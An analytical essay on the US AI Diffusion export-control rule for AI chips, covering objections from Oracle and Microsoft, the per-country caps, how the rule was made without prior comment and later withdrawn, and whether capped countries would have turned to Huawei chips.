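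Glueck's most memorable claim was that the 7% limit "effectively shrinks 143 countries down to three and a half". In a footnote he divided the share for the whole second tier by the share for one country:

25 ÷ 7 ≈ 3.57

The arithmetic is correct, but it gives only the number of countries in which a company could build up to the maximum. The company could reach many more countries by building less in each. A company with 1 million H100s could have put 10,000 in each of 25 countries, or about 1,750 in each of Glueck's 143.

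The 7% per-country limit would have made companies spread their chips out. A company that could otherwise have put its whole 25% in Malaysia would have needed at least four countries to use it all, since three would have allowed only 21%. The overall 25% limit, not the 7% limit, made second-tier countries compete with one another.

Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) makes a more careful version of the argument. It predicts that each company would concentrate on the three countries where it could most easily sell its full 7%, probably large markets such as India and Brazil, and that most others would get few chips. This is plausible because a cloud company saves money by building a few large sites, but the same savings would lead it to neglect small markets even without a limit. Different companies might also have chosen different countries,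 and a country none of them chose would still have had its own allocation of 50,000 H100s, plus small orders.

Smith named nine second-tier countries where American companies, including Microsoft, had significant data centres: Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. His list suggests that some companies would have operated in more than three such countries. Dividing 25% equally among nine countries gives about 2.8% each, well below the limit for one country. The 25% limit could therefore have constrained a company spread as widely as Microsoft more than the single-country limit.

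### The security standard

BIS based its security requirements for universal users on FedRAMP High, a government cloud standard. Glueck objected that one of the standard's controls, SA-9(5), requires data centres to be in places under US jurisdiction. He concluded that no data centre abroad could meet the standard.

BIS would not have meant this as a literal ban on all foreign data centres, because the same guidelines set detailed limits for them and let an American company keep up to half its computing power outside the United States. Such a ban would also have made universal status useless, since its main purpose was to let companies build abroad.

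The wording also left room for a looser reading. Data centres had to be "consistent with the security requirements associated with FedRAMP High", and to follow the underlying technical standard in a way certified as appropriate for the rule. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, took this to mean standards equivalent to FedRAMP High. But the questions and answers BIS published with the rule referred simply to "compliance with FedRAMP High", which is closer to Glueck's reading. BIS could have removed the doubt with one sentence exempting foreign sites from the location requirement.

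The cost was a more serious problem. In his January post Glueck wrote that thousands of existing commercial data centres did not meet the standard and had no reason to. Universal users also had to pay for yearly assessments and notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new data centre, according to the rule's text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, was less worried. He said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast discussion of the rule, that the big cloud companies had the lawyers and staff to cope and already had FedRAMP certification. That certification, which is for services sold to the US government, would not automatically have covered an ordinary data centre in Jakarta, but it would have given the company experience with the process.

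Glueck added in February that the FedRAMP High standard applied in first-tier countries too. This was at most partly right. A company could ship chips to its own data centre in Berlin under the exemption for first-tier countries, which did not require FedRAMP High. If the company also held universal status so that it could build in India, the requirements of that status might have extended to Berlin, because BIS applied them to the user's "datacenters" without limiting them to the second tier. Other passages tied the status to specific data centres, so it was unclear whether the requirements covered Berlin.

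### Other people's buildings

Cloud companies sometimes run their chips outside their own data centres. Some install equipment in a bank's building, or provide a "sovereign cloud", which keeps a country's data within its borders and often under local control. In January Glueck asked how the rule would treat these arrangements.

The final text's treatment of sovereign clouds was bad for Oracle. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed universal status, which only companies based in the first tier could get. Oracle therefore could not have used its own status to supply chips for an Indian telecoms company to run. BIS was more flexible about landlords and security contractors, from whom it might accept written assurances. The sovereign cloud problem was one of Glueck's best objections to the rule, though he raised it only as a question.

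He was less convincing when he called the exception for small orders "essentially a null set", meaning that it allowed too few chips to matter. This was nearly true for Oracle's own data centres, because they would all have shared one limit of about 1,700 H100s a year.

But BIS allowed a first-tier owner to count chips against the limit of another company that would operate them. Oracle could have used this to install up to 1,700 H100s a year at each Indian bank that ran the equipment itself. That would have covered many of the ordinary business uses Glueck wanted to protect. He was writing about a draft, which may not have included this provision, and he did not repeat the complaint in February.

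His January post also claimed that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80%. Nvidia, the largest of them, earned about 53% of its revenue abroad that year, so even losing every foreign customer would not have cut its revenue by 80%.

### Why Oracle objected to more than Microsoft did

The simplest explanation for the difference is how much each company planned to build in Malaysia. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) compared the limits with the data-centre database of their research firm, SemiAnalysis. They expected most of the largest American cloud companies to stay well within the limits for several years. Microsoft would come very close to a limit if it built everything it planned in Malaysia, and Oracle was "way over".

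They do not give Oracle's percentage in the free part of their analysis. An automatically generated podcast summary on TubeGraph says that Oracle had planned to have 20% of its capacity in Malaysia. That is weak evidence for an exact number, but it shows what being far over the limit might have meant. Suppose Oracle planned to install 20 of every 100 chips in Malaysia and the other 80 elsewhere. To meet the 7% limit without changing its other plans, it would have had to cut the 20 to 6:

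6 ÷ (80 + 6) ≈ 7%

Oracle could also have kept all 20 by building nearly three times as much computing power in total, with none of the extra in Malaysia. Either way, it would have had to change its business much more than Microsoft, which already planned to spend most of that year's $80 billion AI budget in the United States.

Glueck did not mention one way that Oracle may have been able to avoid the limit. The geographic shares applied only to universal users, but a company from the first tier could instead apply to become a national validated end user in Malaysia. That would have allowed it about 100,000 H100s there by the end of 2025 and 320,000 in 2027. Applicants from second-tier countries needed an arrangement between governments, so an American company might have qualified more easily than a Malaysian one. But BIS might have refused to let Oracle avoid the shares this way, especially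 if Oracle also wanted universal status for the rest of the world.

As a national user, Oracle would also have had to give BIS a list of its customers, which would have drawn attention to its business with ByteDance. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on ChinaTalk that ByteDance was among Oracle's top customers and that some of Oracle's capacity in Malaysia was probably for it. The rule would generally have allowed such rentals, but not for training the most advanced models without permission.

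One of Glueck's main arguments was that cloud companies know where their chips are and what they are being used for, because they own and operate them. This addresses the worry about smuggling well, since Oracle was unlikely to lose track of thousands of processors. It is less reassuring about renting chips to Chinese developers, because Oracle earned money from that business.

The two companies also sold different things. Goodrich argued that Oracle would suffer almost as much as the chipmakers, because it built GPUs into hardware that it sold as part of a package. The universal route helped a company run its own data centres abroad, but was much less useful to one that wanted to supply equipment to its customers.

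Microsoft had more to gain from a revised rule. It had worked under similar security conditions in its deal with G42 in the UAE, and it could spread the cost of compliance over a very large business. If the administration had followed Smith's advice, Microsoft would have kept a single approval for most of the world, with no limit on how much it could build. Smaller competitors could have built more too, but they would still have had to meet security standards that Microsoft could more easily afford.

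Smith's willingness to keep the restrictions on use was still a real concession. Patel and his co-authors thought cloud companies would have to monitor what customers did on clusters of 10,000 chips or more, which would make it hard to promise those customers confidentiality.

Smith's example of the harm to Microsoft was weaker than his general argument. He had just been in Warsaw with Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, to announce a $700 million expansion of Microsoft's data centres. At about $30,000 a chip, that would have bought

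$700,000,000 ÷ $30,000 ≈ 23,000 H100s

if Microsoft had spent nothing on buildings, power or ordinary servers. Even counting only the Nvidia chips it reportedly bought in 2024, Microsoft could have placed about 34,000 in Poland. The rule would therefore have allowed this investment, provided Microsoft had room within its 25% for the whole second tier.

But Smith's main complaint was that customers worried about whether Microsoft could sell them enough computing power in future. A Polish bank choosing a cloud company for the next ten years could reasonably worry about this even if the company was far below the limit. Smith also noted that factory workers in Indiana were making generators for the Polish data centres, a good example to give an administration concerned about the trade deficit.

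### Did the rule favour the largest cloud companies?

Patel and his co-authors accused Microsoft, Amazon and Google of "regulatory capture", in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Brookings similarly predicted that universal users would become a privileged cartel and press the government to protect their position.

The rule did give these companies important advantages over local rivals. Lennart Heim of RAND pointed out on ChinaTalk that Microsoft could expand across the second tier with one approval, while G42 would have needed one for each country. A small cloud company might never have managed the paperwork. Jordan Schneider, the host, gave the example of Brunei, which might have rented from Amazon instead of building its own AI data centre with Nvidia's help.

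In the Gulf, American companies with universal status would even have been better off than under the existing rules, because one authorisation would have replaced a separate licence for each shipment.

However, the advantage was much greater across many countries than within one. A national champion with approved status could have installed about 320,000 H100s at home by 2027. To match that in the same country, a universal user would have needed a worldwide total of

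320,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 4.6 million H100s

A few very large domestic companies could therefore have competed with American companies in local markets, if they got approval. Most domestic companies were much smaller, and the rule would have hurt them more.

The limits also affected competition among American companies. The percentages were the same for everyone, but a company with 200,000 H100s could put only 14,000 in one country, which might not be enough to win a large customer from a rival that could put 70,000 there. Oracle had apparently planned to expand abroad faster than the number of chips it had in the United States would allow, so it would have lost ground to companies with more chips there. Heim thought the government had probably set the percentages knowing that existing AI computing power already met them overall. If so, they would have preserved the existing geographic distribution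 and penalised companies that departed from it.

None of this proves regulatory capture. Microsoft lobbied against the rule before its release, and no public evidence shows that Amazon or Google asked for it. Officials could also have preferred large American companies for security reasons, since BIS can inspect a few big operators more easily than hundreds of small ones. Glueck wrote that the rule's supporters in government claimed to be protecting American cloud companies from foreign competition, and he rejected that help as unnecessary.

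The rule therefore favoured the largest cloud companies over most local ones, whatever its drafters intended. The large companies were not necessarily better off under it, because they already led the market and, before January 2025, could build as much as they liked in most second-tier countries.

### Google, Amazon and the smaller providers

Google objected to the rule in its March 2025 comments on the Trump administration's planned AI strategy. It said the national security goals were valid but the rule imposed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", Fortune (2025) reports. Google wanted export controls that let American companies sell AI services abroad, but it does not seem to have published a detailed alternative like Smith's. Patel and his co-authors expected Google to be comfortably within the shares, so its complaint was probably more about compliance costs and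 future growth than about existing plans.

Amazon, the largest cloud company, seems to have taken no public position of its own. Schneider named it on ChinaTalk among the companies that did not support the rule, but cited no statement from it. Like Google, Amazon could leave the public argument to Oracle and trade associations.

The smaller companies that specialise in renting GPUs, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, also seem to have stayed out of the public debate. Patel and his co-authors thought the rule would hardly affect the largest of these companies, because they were expanding mainly in first-tier countries and could get licences for other countries.

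Developers that build data centres to lease to cloud companies had more to lose. In Brazil, Scala Data Centers was planning a 4.75-gigawatt campus. The 70,000 H100s that our larger company could have placed in Brazil would have drawn about 98 megawatts, or 2% of the site's planned capacity. Scala would have needed 48 tenants of that size to fill the campus with AI chips. Few companies had that many chips, so the project would have depended on a change in the rule or on a tenant with national approval. Many such projects never get built, and Scala had not yet found a tenant rich enough to use the whole site.

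### After the rule

The rule's withdrawal in May 2025 came closer to what Oracle had asked for than to Microsoft's request. BIS dropped the security standards that Microsoft had wanted to keep, along with the caps. But it did not issue the proposed rule that Oracle's Glueck had requested.

The November 2026 rule exempts American-owned buyers without limiting the share of their chips they can place in particular countries, so it did not bring back the problem Oracle had with its Malaysian plans. But the rule's limits on chip rentals also apply to American operators and could affect Oracle's business with ByteDance.

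## The complaint that the rule was issued without prior comment

Oracle asked for a fresh start, with a proposed rule and time for consultation, as American technology associations had been doing since December 2024. The associations objected to how BIS had made the AI Diffusion Rule as well as to its contents. BIS was legally free to skip the usual consultation, but the associations could still argue that doing so was unwise.

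### How agencies usually make rules

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US agency normally publishes a proposed rule, collects public comments and then issues a final rule that responds to the main ones. This often takes more than a year. Companies can sue if the agency skips a step or ignores a serious objection, and a court can strike the rule down.

An agency collects comments on an interim final rule after it takes effect, and can revise the rule later but doesn't have to. Glueck of Oracle compared the name to "jumbo shrimp" and wrote that there was nothing interim about such a rule. That was a little unfair to BIS, which had issued its October 2022 chip controls as an interim final rule and rewritten them a year later.

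BIS could issue the rule without prior comment because it acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 1762 of that act (50 U.S.C. § 4821) exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirement to propose a rule and take comments, and from its right to challenge an agency's decision in court. The usual argument for the first exemption is that a long public debate would let buyers stock up before a control began. The second exemption leaves a company that wanted a hearing with almost no way to demand one.

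The previous export law had the same exemption, but Congress also stated its intent, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* section, that officials should propose controls first "to the extent practicable", with a real opportunity for comment. The associations could appeal to that old preference, but the U.S. Code's *Export Administration* chapter now lists the section as repealed, and section 1762 contains no such statement.

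The president must still notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee before amending the export regulations, and explain why, but doesn't need their approval. In their letters, none of the associations accused the administration of skipping this step.

### What the associations objected to

Five associations wrote to President Biden's chief of staff and national security adviser on 20 December 2024 (SIIA, *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework*, 2024). They included the SIA and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They sent copies to the two committees that the president had to notify. ITI wrote again on 7 January 2025, to Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. On 13 January, the day BIS released the rule, six associations wrote to Biden (NFTC, *Export Controls Rulemaking*,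 2025). The letters combine several complaints that are easier to judge separately.

The plainest complaint was that BIS had published no proposed version. It had not even issued a notice asking for information before drafting the rule. A few days before the release, the SIA wanted BIS either to issue a proposed rule that the Trump administration could take over or to leave the matter alone, according to eeNews Europe's *SIA, Nvidia slam proposed global restrictions on US AI chip exports*. A proposed rule would have had no effect until the new officials finalized it, while the interim final rule would bind exporters from 15 May unless they stopped it.

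It is harder to settle whether BIS consulted anyone, since Raimondo said it had and Glueck said it had not. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) softened its wording over time. In early January it said BIS had developed the rule "without industry input". On the day the rule was released, it complained of a lack of "meaningful" input in *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025). By April it was objecting to the lack of "formal industry consultation" in its comment to BIS (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2025).

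The later versions of the complaint do not rule out informal talks. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied against the rule before its release, so some contact clearly took place. Most likely, officials heard the companies' objections but never formally showed them a draft or systematically collected their data.

Industry groups also objected to the timing. Freifeld reported for Reuters that Jason Oxman, ITI's chief executive, criticised the administration's "insistence" on publishing the rule in Biden's last days. The six associations told Biden that officials who had played no part in drafting the rule would have to deal with any mistakes. They saw a pattern, because BIS had issued controls on memory chips on 5 December and was about to tighten them while the public was still commenting on the first version. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had signed the December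 letter, repeated its concern about the rule's "rushed nature" in a statement (CCIA, 2025).

Glueck also complained about length and novelty. He counted more than 200 pages in the draft and eight new acronyms, and wrote that BIS was regulating nearly all commercial cloud computing for the first time in history. The published rule fills only 41 pages of the Federal Register, but those are dense pages with about 48,600 words. At 200 pages that would be

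48,600 ÷ 200 ≈ 243 words per page

which is normal for a double-spaced typescript, so the published text was probably about as long as the draft. A long text is no worse for being long, but it takes companies more time to check, and the novelty made mistakes more likely.

The December letter contained a more technical charge. The five associations understood that officials had labelled the rule "not economically significant", which spares an agency some of the White House's requirements for costly regulations. They replied that the AI industry was worth many times the $200 million threshold. This compares the wrong things, because the threshold applies to a rule's yearly effect on the economy. But the caps might well have passed the right test too. At $30,000 a chip, it would have taken only

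$200,000,000 ÷ $30,000 ≈ 6,700 H100s

a year in lost sales. BIS could have answered that chips were scarce and Nvidia would have sold the blocked ones elsewhere. The Trump administration was no stricter about labels. The official record of the rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) shows that it put its own plan to rescind the rule in the category "Other Significant", one step below the economically significant rules.

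Members of Congress said less about procedure than the associations did. Senator Ted Cruz complained about the lack of consultation, but he led the Senate Commerce Committee, which is not one of the two committees the law names, so the president could have met his legal duty without informing him.

### What officials answered

BIS's main defense was the 120 days before anyone had to comply, which it wrote would give companies time to study the rule and comment on it. It cited the 2018 act's requirement that export rules be "transparent, predictable, and timely". The period ended on 15 May, and shipments already on their way by then could still arrive up to 16 June.

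The draft Glueck described on 5 January allowed only 60 days. BIS doubled the period at a late stage, perhaps partly because of the industry's protests. The six associations overlooked the delay when they told Biden that his agencies' last-minute rules required immediate compliance.

However, the comment period also ended on 15 May, so BIS could not have read the last comments, let alone acted on them, before exporters had to comply. The SIA filed its comment a month early for that reason.

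Officials could also argue that the rule was urgent. The White House considered it essential not to let the technology move offshore, and developers were already choosing sites for their next data centres. Once a company has built abroad, Washington cannot easily move the chips back. But if the danger could wait until May, BIS did not have to act in the second week of January. It could have spent 60 of the same 120 days taking comments and the other 60 revising the text. That would have been very fast for such a complicated rule. It would also have left Trump's officials to finish the work, which is probably why BIS acted before the inauguration.

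That deadline gave the outgoing administration less power than the associations feared. The new administration took office 115 days before the compliance date, so it had enough time to change or stop the rule.

The rule also built on the 2022 and 2023 chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had taken comments on those controls and had worked with other departments on the new rule. Neither replaced asking companies about the caps, because the earlier controls had no caps and the other departments were not chip sellers. BIS held a one-hour public briefing online on 15 January, but this was two days after the rule's release.

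The Commerce Department had sought public comment on other AI rules. In January 2024 it proposed requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of their foreign customers, and associations objected in CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024). Later that year BIS proposed requiring developers to report on their most advanced models and largest clusters, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for yearly instead of quarterly reports in its *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024). These proposals rested on other laws, which lack the exemption from public comment that export controls have. They show that the department could discuss sensitive AI policy in public. But neither became final before Biden left office, which supports the view that a proposal in January 2025 would have come too late for his administration to finish.

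### The comments BIS received

The public docket for the rule held 67 comments by 17 May 2025, a small number for a regulation that covered most of the world. Many companies had probably found quicker ways to reach an administration that was already reconsidering the rule. Google made its case in comments on the planned AI strategy. TechNet, another technology association, wrote directly to Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, on 20 March. In its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), TechNet asked for targeted restrictions, strong enforcement and work with allies.

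The official docket summary does not list the commenters, and BIS let companies keep confidential business information out of the public versions of their comments. Three organizations that published their own comments held widely different positions. Anthropic wanted a stronger rule. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) wanted equal treatment for EU members and argued that the US and the EU should share capabilities along the whole AI supply chain. The SIA asked for a "re-think" and wanted a simpler rule, based on accurate market data and on whether foreign suppliers could offer comparable chips.

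The SIA's comment is the best evidence that BIS would have benefited from seeking comment first. Much of it concerns drafting problems that have little to do with the merits of caps. For small orders, BIS defined "ultimate consignee" as the buyer's ultimate parent company, but elsewhere in the regulations the term means the party abroad that receives the goods. Access depended on where a company had its headquarters, but the SIA found no definition of "headquartered". The exception for factories covered making and storing chips but not repairing them, because the regulations class repair as "use".

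BIS also banned the use of distributors for small orders because it wanted the exporter to know who would end up with the chips. The SIA answered that even when a distributor handles the sale, the maker of a data-centre system usually has to know who the end user is to match the equipment to the site's power and networks.

The SIA also found that the rule might count the same chips more than once, because chips cross several borders while companies make, cut and package them. Another BIS rule, published a day later, presumed that many unfinished chips were powerful AI processors until someone showed otherwise. In the SIA's example, chips totaling 0.9 million TPP counted as 2.7 million because they counted against three countries' allocations. The SIA warned that countries with large packaging industries would exceed their caps without gaining any computing power. It probably overstated the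 problem, since the exception for factories should have kept many such shipments out of the count. But BIS could have removed the doubt with one sentence if someone had raised it before the rule was issued.

The SIA wrote that BIS had put more than 20 NATO allies in the second tier, but the correct number was 19.

Most of these repairs would not have weakened the controls. Comments on a proposed rule would probably have revealed the need for them, as well as the contradiction between two passages on whether a national validated end user needed an agreement between governments. This is a better argument for consultation than the associations' general appeals to regulatory norms. Comments might still not have changed the caps or the list of favoured countries, which were deliberate choices.

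### Law and politics

None of the main complaints was a promising basis for a lawsuit. Section 1762 allowed BIS to issue the rule without proposing it first or consulting companies. A president keeps his full powers until his successor takes the oath, and no law limits the length of a regulation. The label "not economically significant" was governed by an executive order, which courts do not normally enforce against the government. A company might still have argued that BIS had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win than an ordinary challenge over the lack of public comment.

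Nobody seems to have sued. Companies had little reason to, since they never had to comply.

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can cancel the rule by a resolution that the president signs. The exemption for export controls does not extend to this act. The new Congress often used the act against other late Biden rules. *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (Jones and Revesz, 2026) lists, for example, a land-use plan for North Dakota dated 14 January 2025, the day after BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule.

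No resolution against the AI Diffusion Rule became law, and there seems to be no record that anyone introduced one. A successful resolution would have barred the agency from later issuing a rule in "substantially the same form." An administration planning its own replacement had a reason to avoid that restriction, and it could get rid of the rule without Congress.

The procedural complaints were therefore political, but they could still be effective because an incoming administration could adopt them without taking a position on how many chips Poland or India should have.

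### The withdrawal and the November 2026 rule

The Trump administration did not consult the public first either.

| Decision | Form | When the public could comment | When it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Interim final rule | For 120 days after publication | After 120 days |
| End of enforcement, May 2025 | Press release | No comment period | At once |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Interim final rule | For 60 days after publication | At once, with 90 days for existing rentals to Chinese companies |

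According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), BIS issued the January 2026 change for chip sales to China as a final rule. BIS apparently did not propose the change first.

The May 2025 press release was the least formal of these decisions. BIS published a web version, in which the department "announced" a rescission, and a PDF, in which it "initiated" one. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked GAO, the congressional auditor, whether the announcement was a rule that BIS should have sent to Congress.

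GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May, found that the planned rescission was not yet final, so there was nothing to review. It found that the order not to enforce was a rule because it was final, applied to everyone and changed policy. The Commerce Department argued that it was only using its discretion over enforcement, and compared the announcement with a 2018 Justice Department memo on prosecuting people who entered the country illegally. GAO replied that the memo had left everyone's legal duties unchanged, whereas BIS had in effect suspended a whole set of licensing and reporting requirements. The department had weakened its case by claiming that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

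Six days later, Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026). By then Pillsbury was warning exporters that the government had five years to pursue violations, even though it was not enforcing the rule. BIS had not sent the press release to Congress.

GAO's finding also made a vote easier to get, because the Senate had decided by 51 to 46 in May 2025 that resolutions against actions GAO considers rules should get the same fast procedure as others, according to LegiList. Warren had already used the act against another BIS decision, a one-year suspension of controls on affiliates of blacklisted companies, in the U.S. Senate's *S.J. Res. 112* (2026). She does not appear to have introduced a similar resolution after the GAO decision. President Trump would almost certainly have vetoed a resolution that restored the rule.

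The exemption that let BIS issue the rule without prior comment would also have let it formally repeal the rule the same way, in a single document, at any time after January 2025. BIS instead tied the repeal to a replacement. It first planned to propose one in August 2025 but missed that date, Baker Botts notes. In February 2026 it sent the White House a final rule, which would have skipped the proposal stage, and withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

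BIS also seems to have caused a problem by dropping the rule without consultation. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren argued that the department's separate rule for chip factories had depended on the worldwide licence requirement. Without that requirement, she wrote, a manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC could again make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries. Outside experts had raised the same issue. A comment period might have exposed it before BIS stopped enforcing the requirement, just as one in 2024 might have exposed the drafting problems the SIA raised. BIS tightened the factory rules in November 2026.

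The May 2025 announcement is defensible because it lifted the requirements before companies had to comply with them, so none had to change its business overnight. Waiting for comments would have let the rule bind exporters in the meantime. Nvidia, which had complained in January that the rule was drafted in secret, welcomed the announcement.

The November 2026 rule is harder to defend on the associations' principles. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) again published no proposed version, and this time buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries needed licences at once. Comments close on 18 January 2027, two months after that requirement began and a month before existing rentals to Chinese companies need a licence. BIS had a better reason to hurry than in 2025, because it was responding to suspected smuggling and a delay would have let buyers stock up. But the rule had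 been in preparation in some form since at least July 2025, which left enough time to ask for comments.

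## The shared warning that buyers would turn to China

Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and the Semiconductor Industry Association disagreed about parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, but all of them warned that countries under the caps would buy Chinese chips and cloud services instead. Policy researchers repeated the warning. Brookings called the caps a "surefire way" to push those countries towards "stronger technology ties with China". The argument suited companies with chips to sell, because it turned a complaint about lost sales into one about national security, but that is no reason to dismiss it. It has four steps:

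1. Some second-tier countries would want more chips than the rule let them buy.
2. A Chinese supplier would have enough chips to offer them.
3. Those chips and their software would be good enough for the buyers' purposes.
4. Once a country had built its systems on Chinese technology, American companies would struggle to win it back.

### Where the caps would have left a shortage

Most second-tier countries would not have run short of chips. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that most data centres contain far fewer than 50,000 advanced chips, so the allocation would have covered much of a typical country's commercial demand. The warning applied to the few countries with much larger plans, such as India, Malaysia and the Gulf states.

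Malaysia is the clearest case. CSIS, using SemiAnalysis data, projected that the country would have about 3.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2027, nearly half of it suited to Nvidia's AI processors. At the 1.4 kilowatts per H100 used above for India, 1.7 gigawatts would hold

1,700,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 1.2 million H100s

or 24 times the country allocation. American cloud companies and approved local ones could have installed some of these outside the allocation, but a large shortage was still likely.

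However, many of the customers facing a shortage would have been Chinese. CSIS expected ByteDance alone to lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia by 2027. Chinese companies rented there partly to use American chips, and had much less reason to rent there to use Chinese ones. Demand for Chinese chips would therefore have been smaller than the shortage, and would have come mainly from local companies and governments.

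### How many chips Huawei makes

The most likely Chinese supplier was Huawei, which sells its AI processors under the name Ascend. Estimates of its output vary widely, partly because some are for finished chips and others are for dies, the pieces of silicon inside them. Huawei's 910C and 950 models each contain two main dies.

One low figure for 2025 comes from an American official quoted in The Exchange Asia's *Huawei Pursues AI Chip Exports to Middle East and Asia*. The Japan Times carried a Bloomberg report on Huawei's production plans. The research group Epoch AI estimated output for 2026 from the memory available to Huawei.

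| Source | Year | Huawei's output |
|---|---|---|
| American official | 2025 | About 200,000 chips |
| The Japan Times | 2025 | About 300,000 of the 910C alone |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 chips |
| The Japan Times | 2026 (plan) | 600,000 of the 910C; up to 1.6 million dies for all models |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million chips |

The official's figure left out 2.9 million dies that Huawei had already obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which probably explains much of the difference. The figure may have been a fair estimate of what China could manufacture, but it understated what Huawei could sell. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, treated 800,000 chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now estimates 800,000.

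Even the higher figures leave Huawei far behind. Epoch AI puts its 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. If Huawei exported every chip, it could fill

880,000 ÷ 50,000 ≈ 18

country allocations, or less than three-quarters of Malaysia's planned AI capacity.

In practice Huawei could spare very few chips for foreign buyers, because Chinese demand already exceeded a million chips in 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report from September, Huawei still could not satisfy its customers at home and had raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60%. DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 of these chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of the roughly 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

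The rule's defenders could answer this warning mainly by pointing out that China would have few chips to export from 2025 to 2027, the years the caps covered. CSIS criticised the rule but agreed that Huawei and other Chinese companies could not replace Nvidia in the short term.

Beijing was backing a campaign to sell Chinese technology abroad, and even with a shortage at home it could have told Huawei to serve a few foreign governments first. A few thousand chips would have been enough for a showcase project, but supplying the countries that the caps left short would have taken hundreds of thousands.

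### Why Huawei cannot simply make more

The main limit is high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers build by stacking memory dies and placing the stacks beside the processor. Without it, a powerful processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that this was enough for one to two million Ascend chips and that the stock will run out in 2026.

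China's own memory makers are only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory in quantity. Of the 1.5 million chips in the 2026 estimate, about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory and 750,000 use a slower kind. Huawei builds the rest with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Other Chinese chip designers, including Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, compete for the same domestic supply, so they could not easily have filled a gap that Huawei left.

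Making the processors themselves has become less of a problem. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would soon have enough capacity to meet Huawei's needs, just as Huawei's stock of TSMC dies ran out. But SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

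American export controls on China caused much of this shortage by restricting both the memory and the machines. As long as those controls worked, Washington could cap sales to other countries with less risk that Huawei would replace Nvidia there. Relaxing them would make the same caps riskier.

### Can many weak chips replace fewer strong ones?

Oracle's Ken Glueck argued that buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. On paper he was right. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at about half the computing speed of an H100, so 100,000 of them would match a country allocation of 50,000 H100s. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each for the 950DT, that would cost

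100,000 × $20,000 = $2 billion

compared with about $1.5 billion for the H100s. A wealthy government that could not get more Nvidia chips might well pay the difference.

Huawei has designed its systems around this approach. It already links 384 chips into one system and plans versions with 8,192. IEEE ComSoc, an engineers' society, reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, conceded that a single Ascend chip could not match Nvidia's but said that Huawei's clusters were the most powerful in the world. The drawback, according to the same report, is heavy power consumption. That would matter less in the Gulf than in Singapore, where electricity is scarce.

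Large systems also lose time moving data between chips. In Huawei's planned system, neighbouring chips exchange data faster than distant ones, so programmers have to arrange the work carefully. Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works.

Glueck's claim also implies a worse supply problem, because Huawei has to export twice as many chips if a buyer needs two Ascends for every H100. Those 100,000 chips would be almost a tenth of all the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026. Eleven countries doubling their allocations in this way would use up the year's expected production.

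Software is a further obstacle. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Huawei's equivalent is much less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete the training, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In September 2026 leading Chinese developers still mostly trained their models on Nvidia chips and relied more on domestic chips to run them.

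Huawei's chips were probably good enough for buyers abroad to run existing models, but risky for training new ones. Many second-tier governments mainly wanted to run chatbots and public services in their own languages, so this part of the warning was more credible than Nvidia's technical lead suggests.

### Many offers, no confirmed sale

Huawei has been trying to export Ascend chips since at least July 2025, two months after BIS dropped the caps. It approached possible buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand with a few thousand of its older 910B chips, according to *Huawei seeks to export AI chips to Middle East, Southeast Asia* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report. The Emiratis, who had just negotiated access to far more, and far better, American chips, showed no interest.

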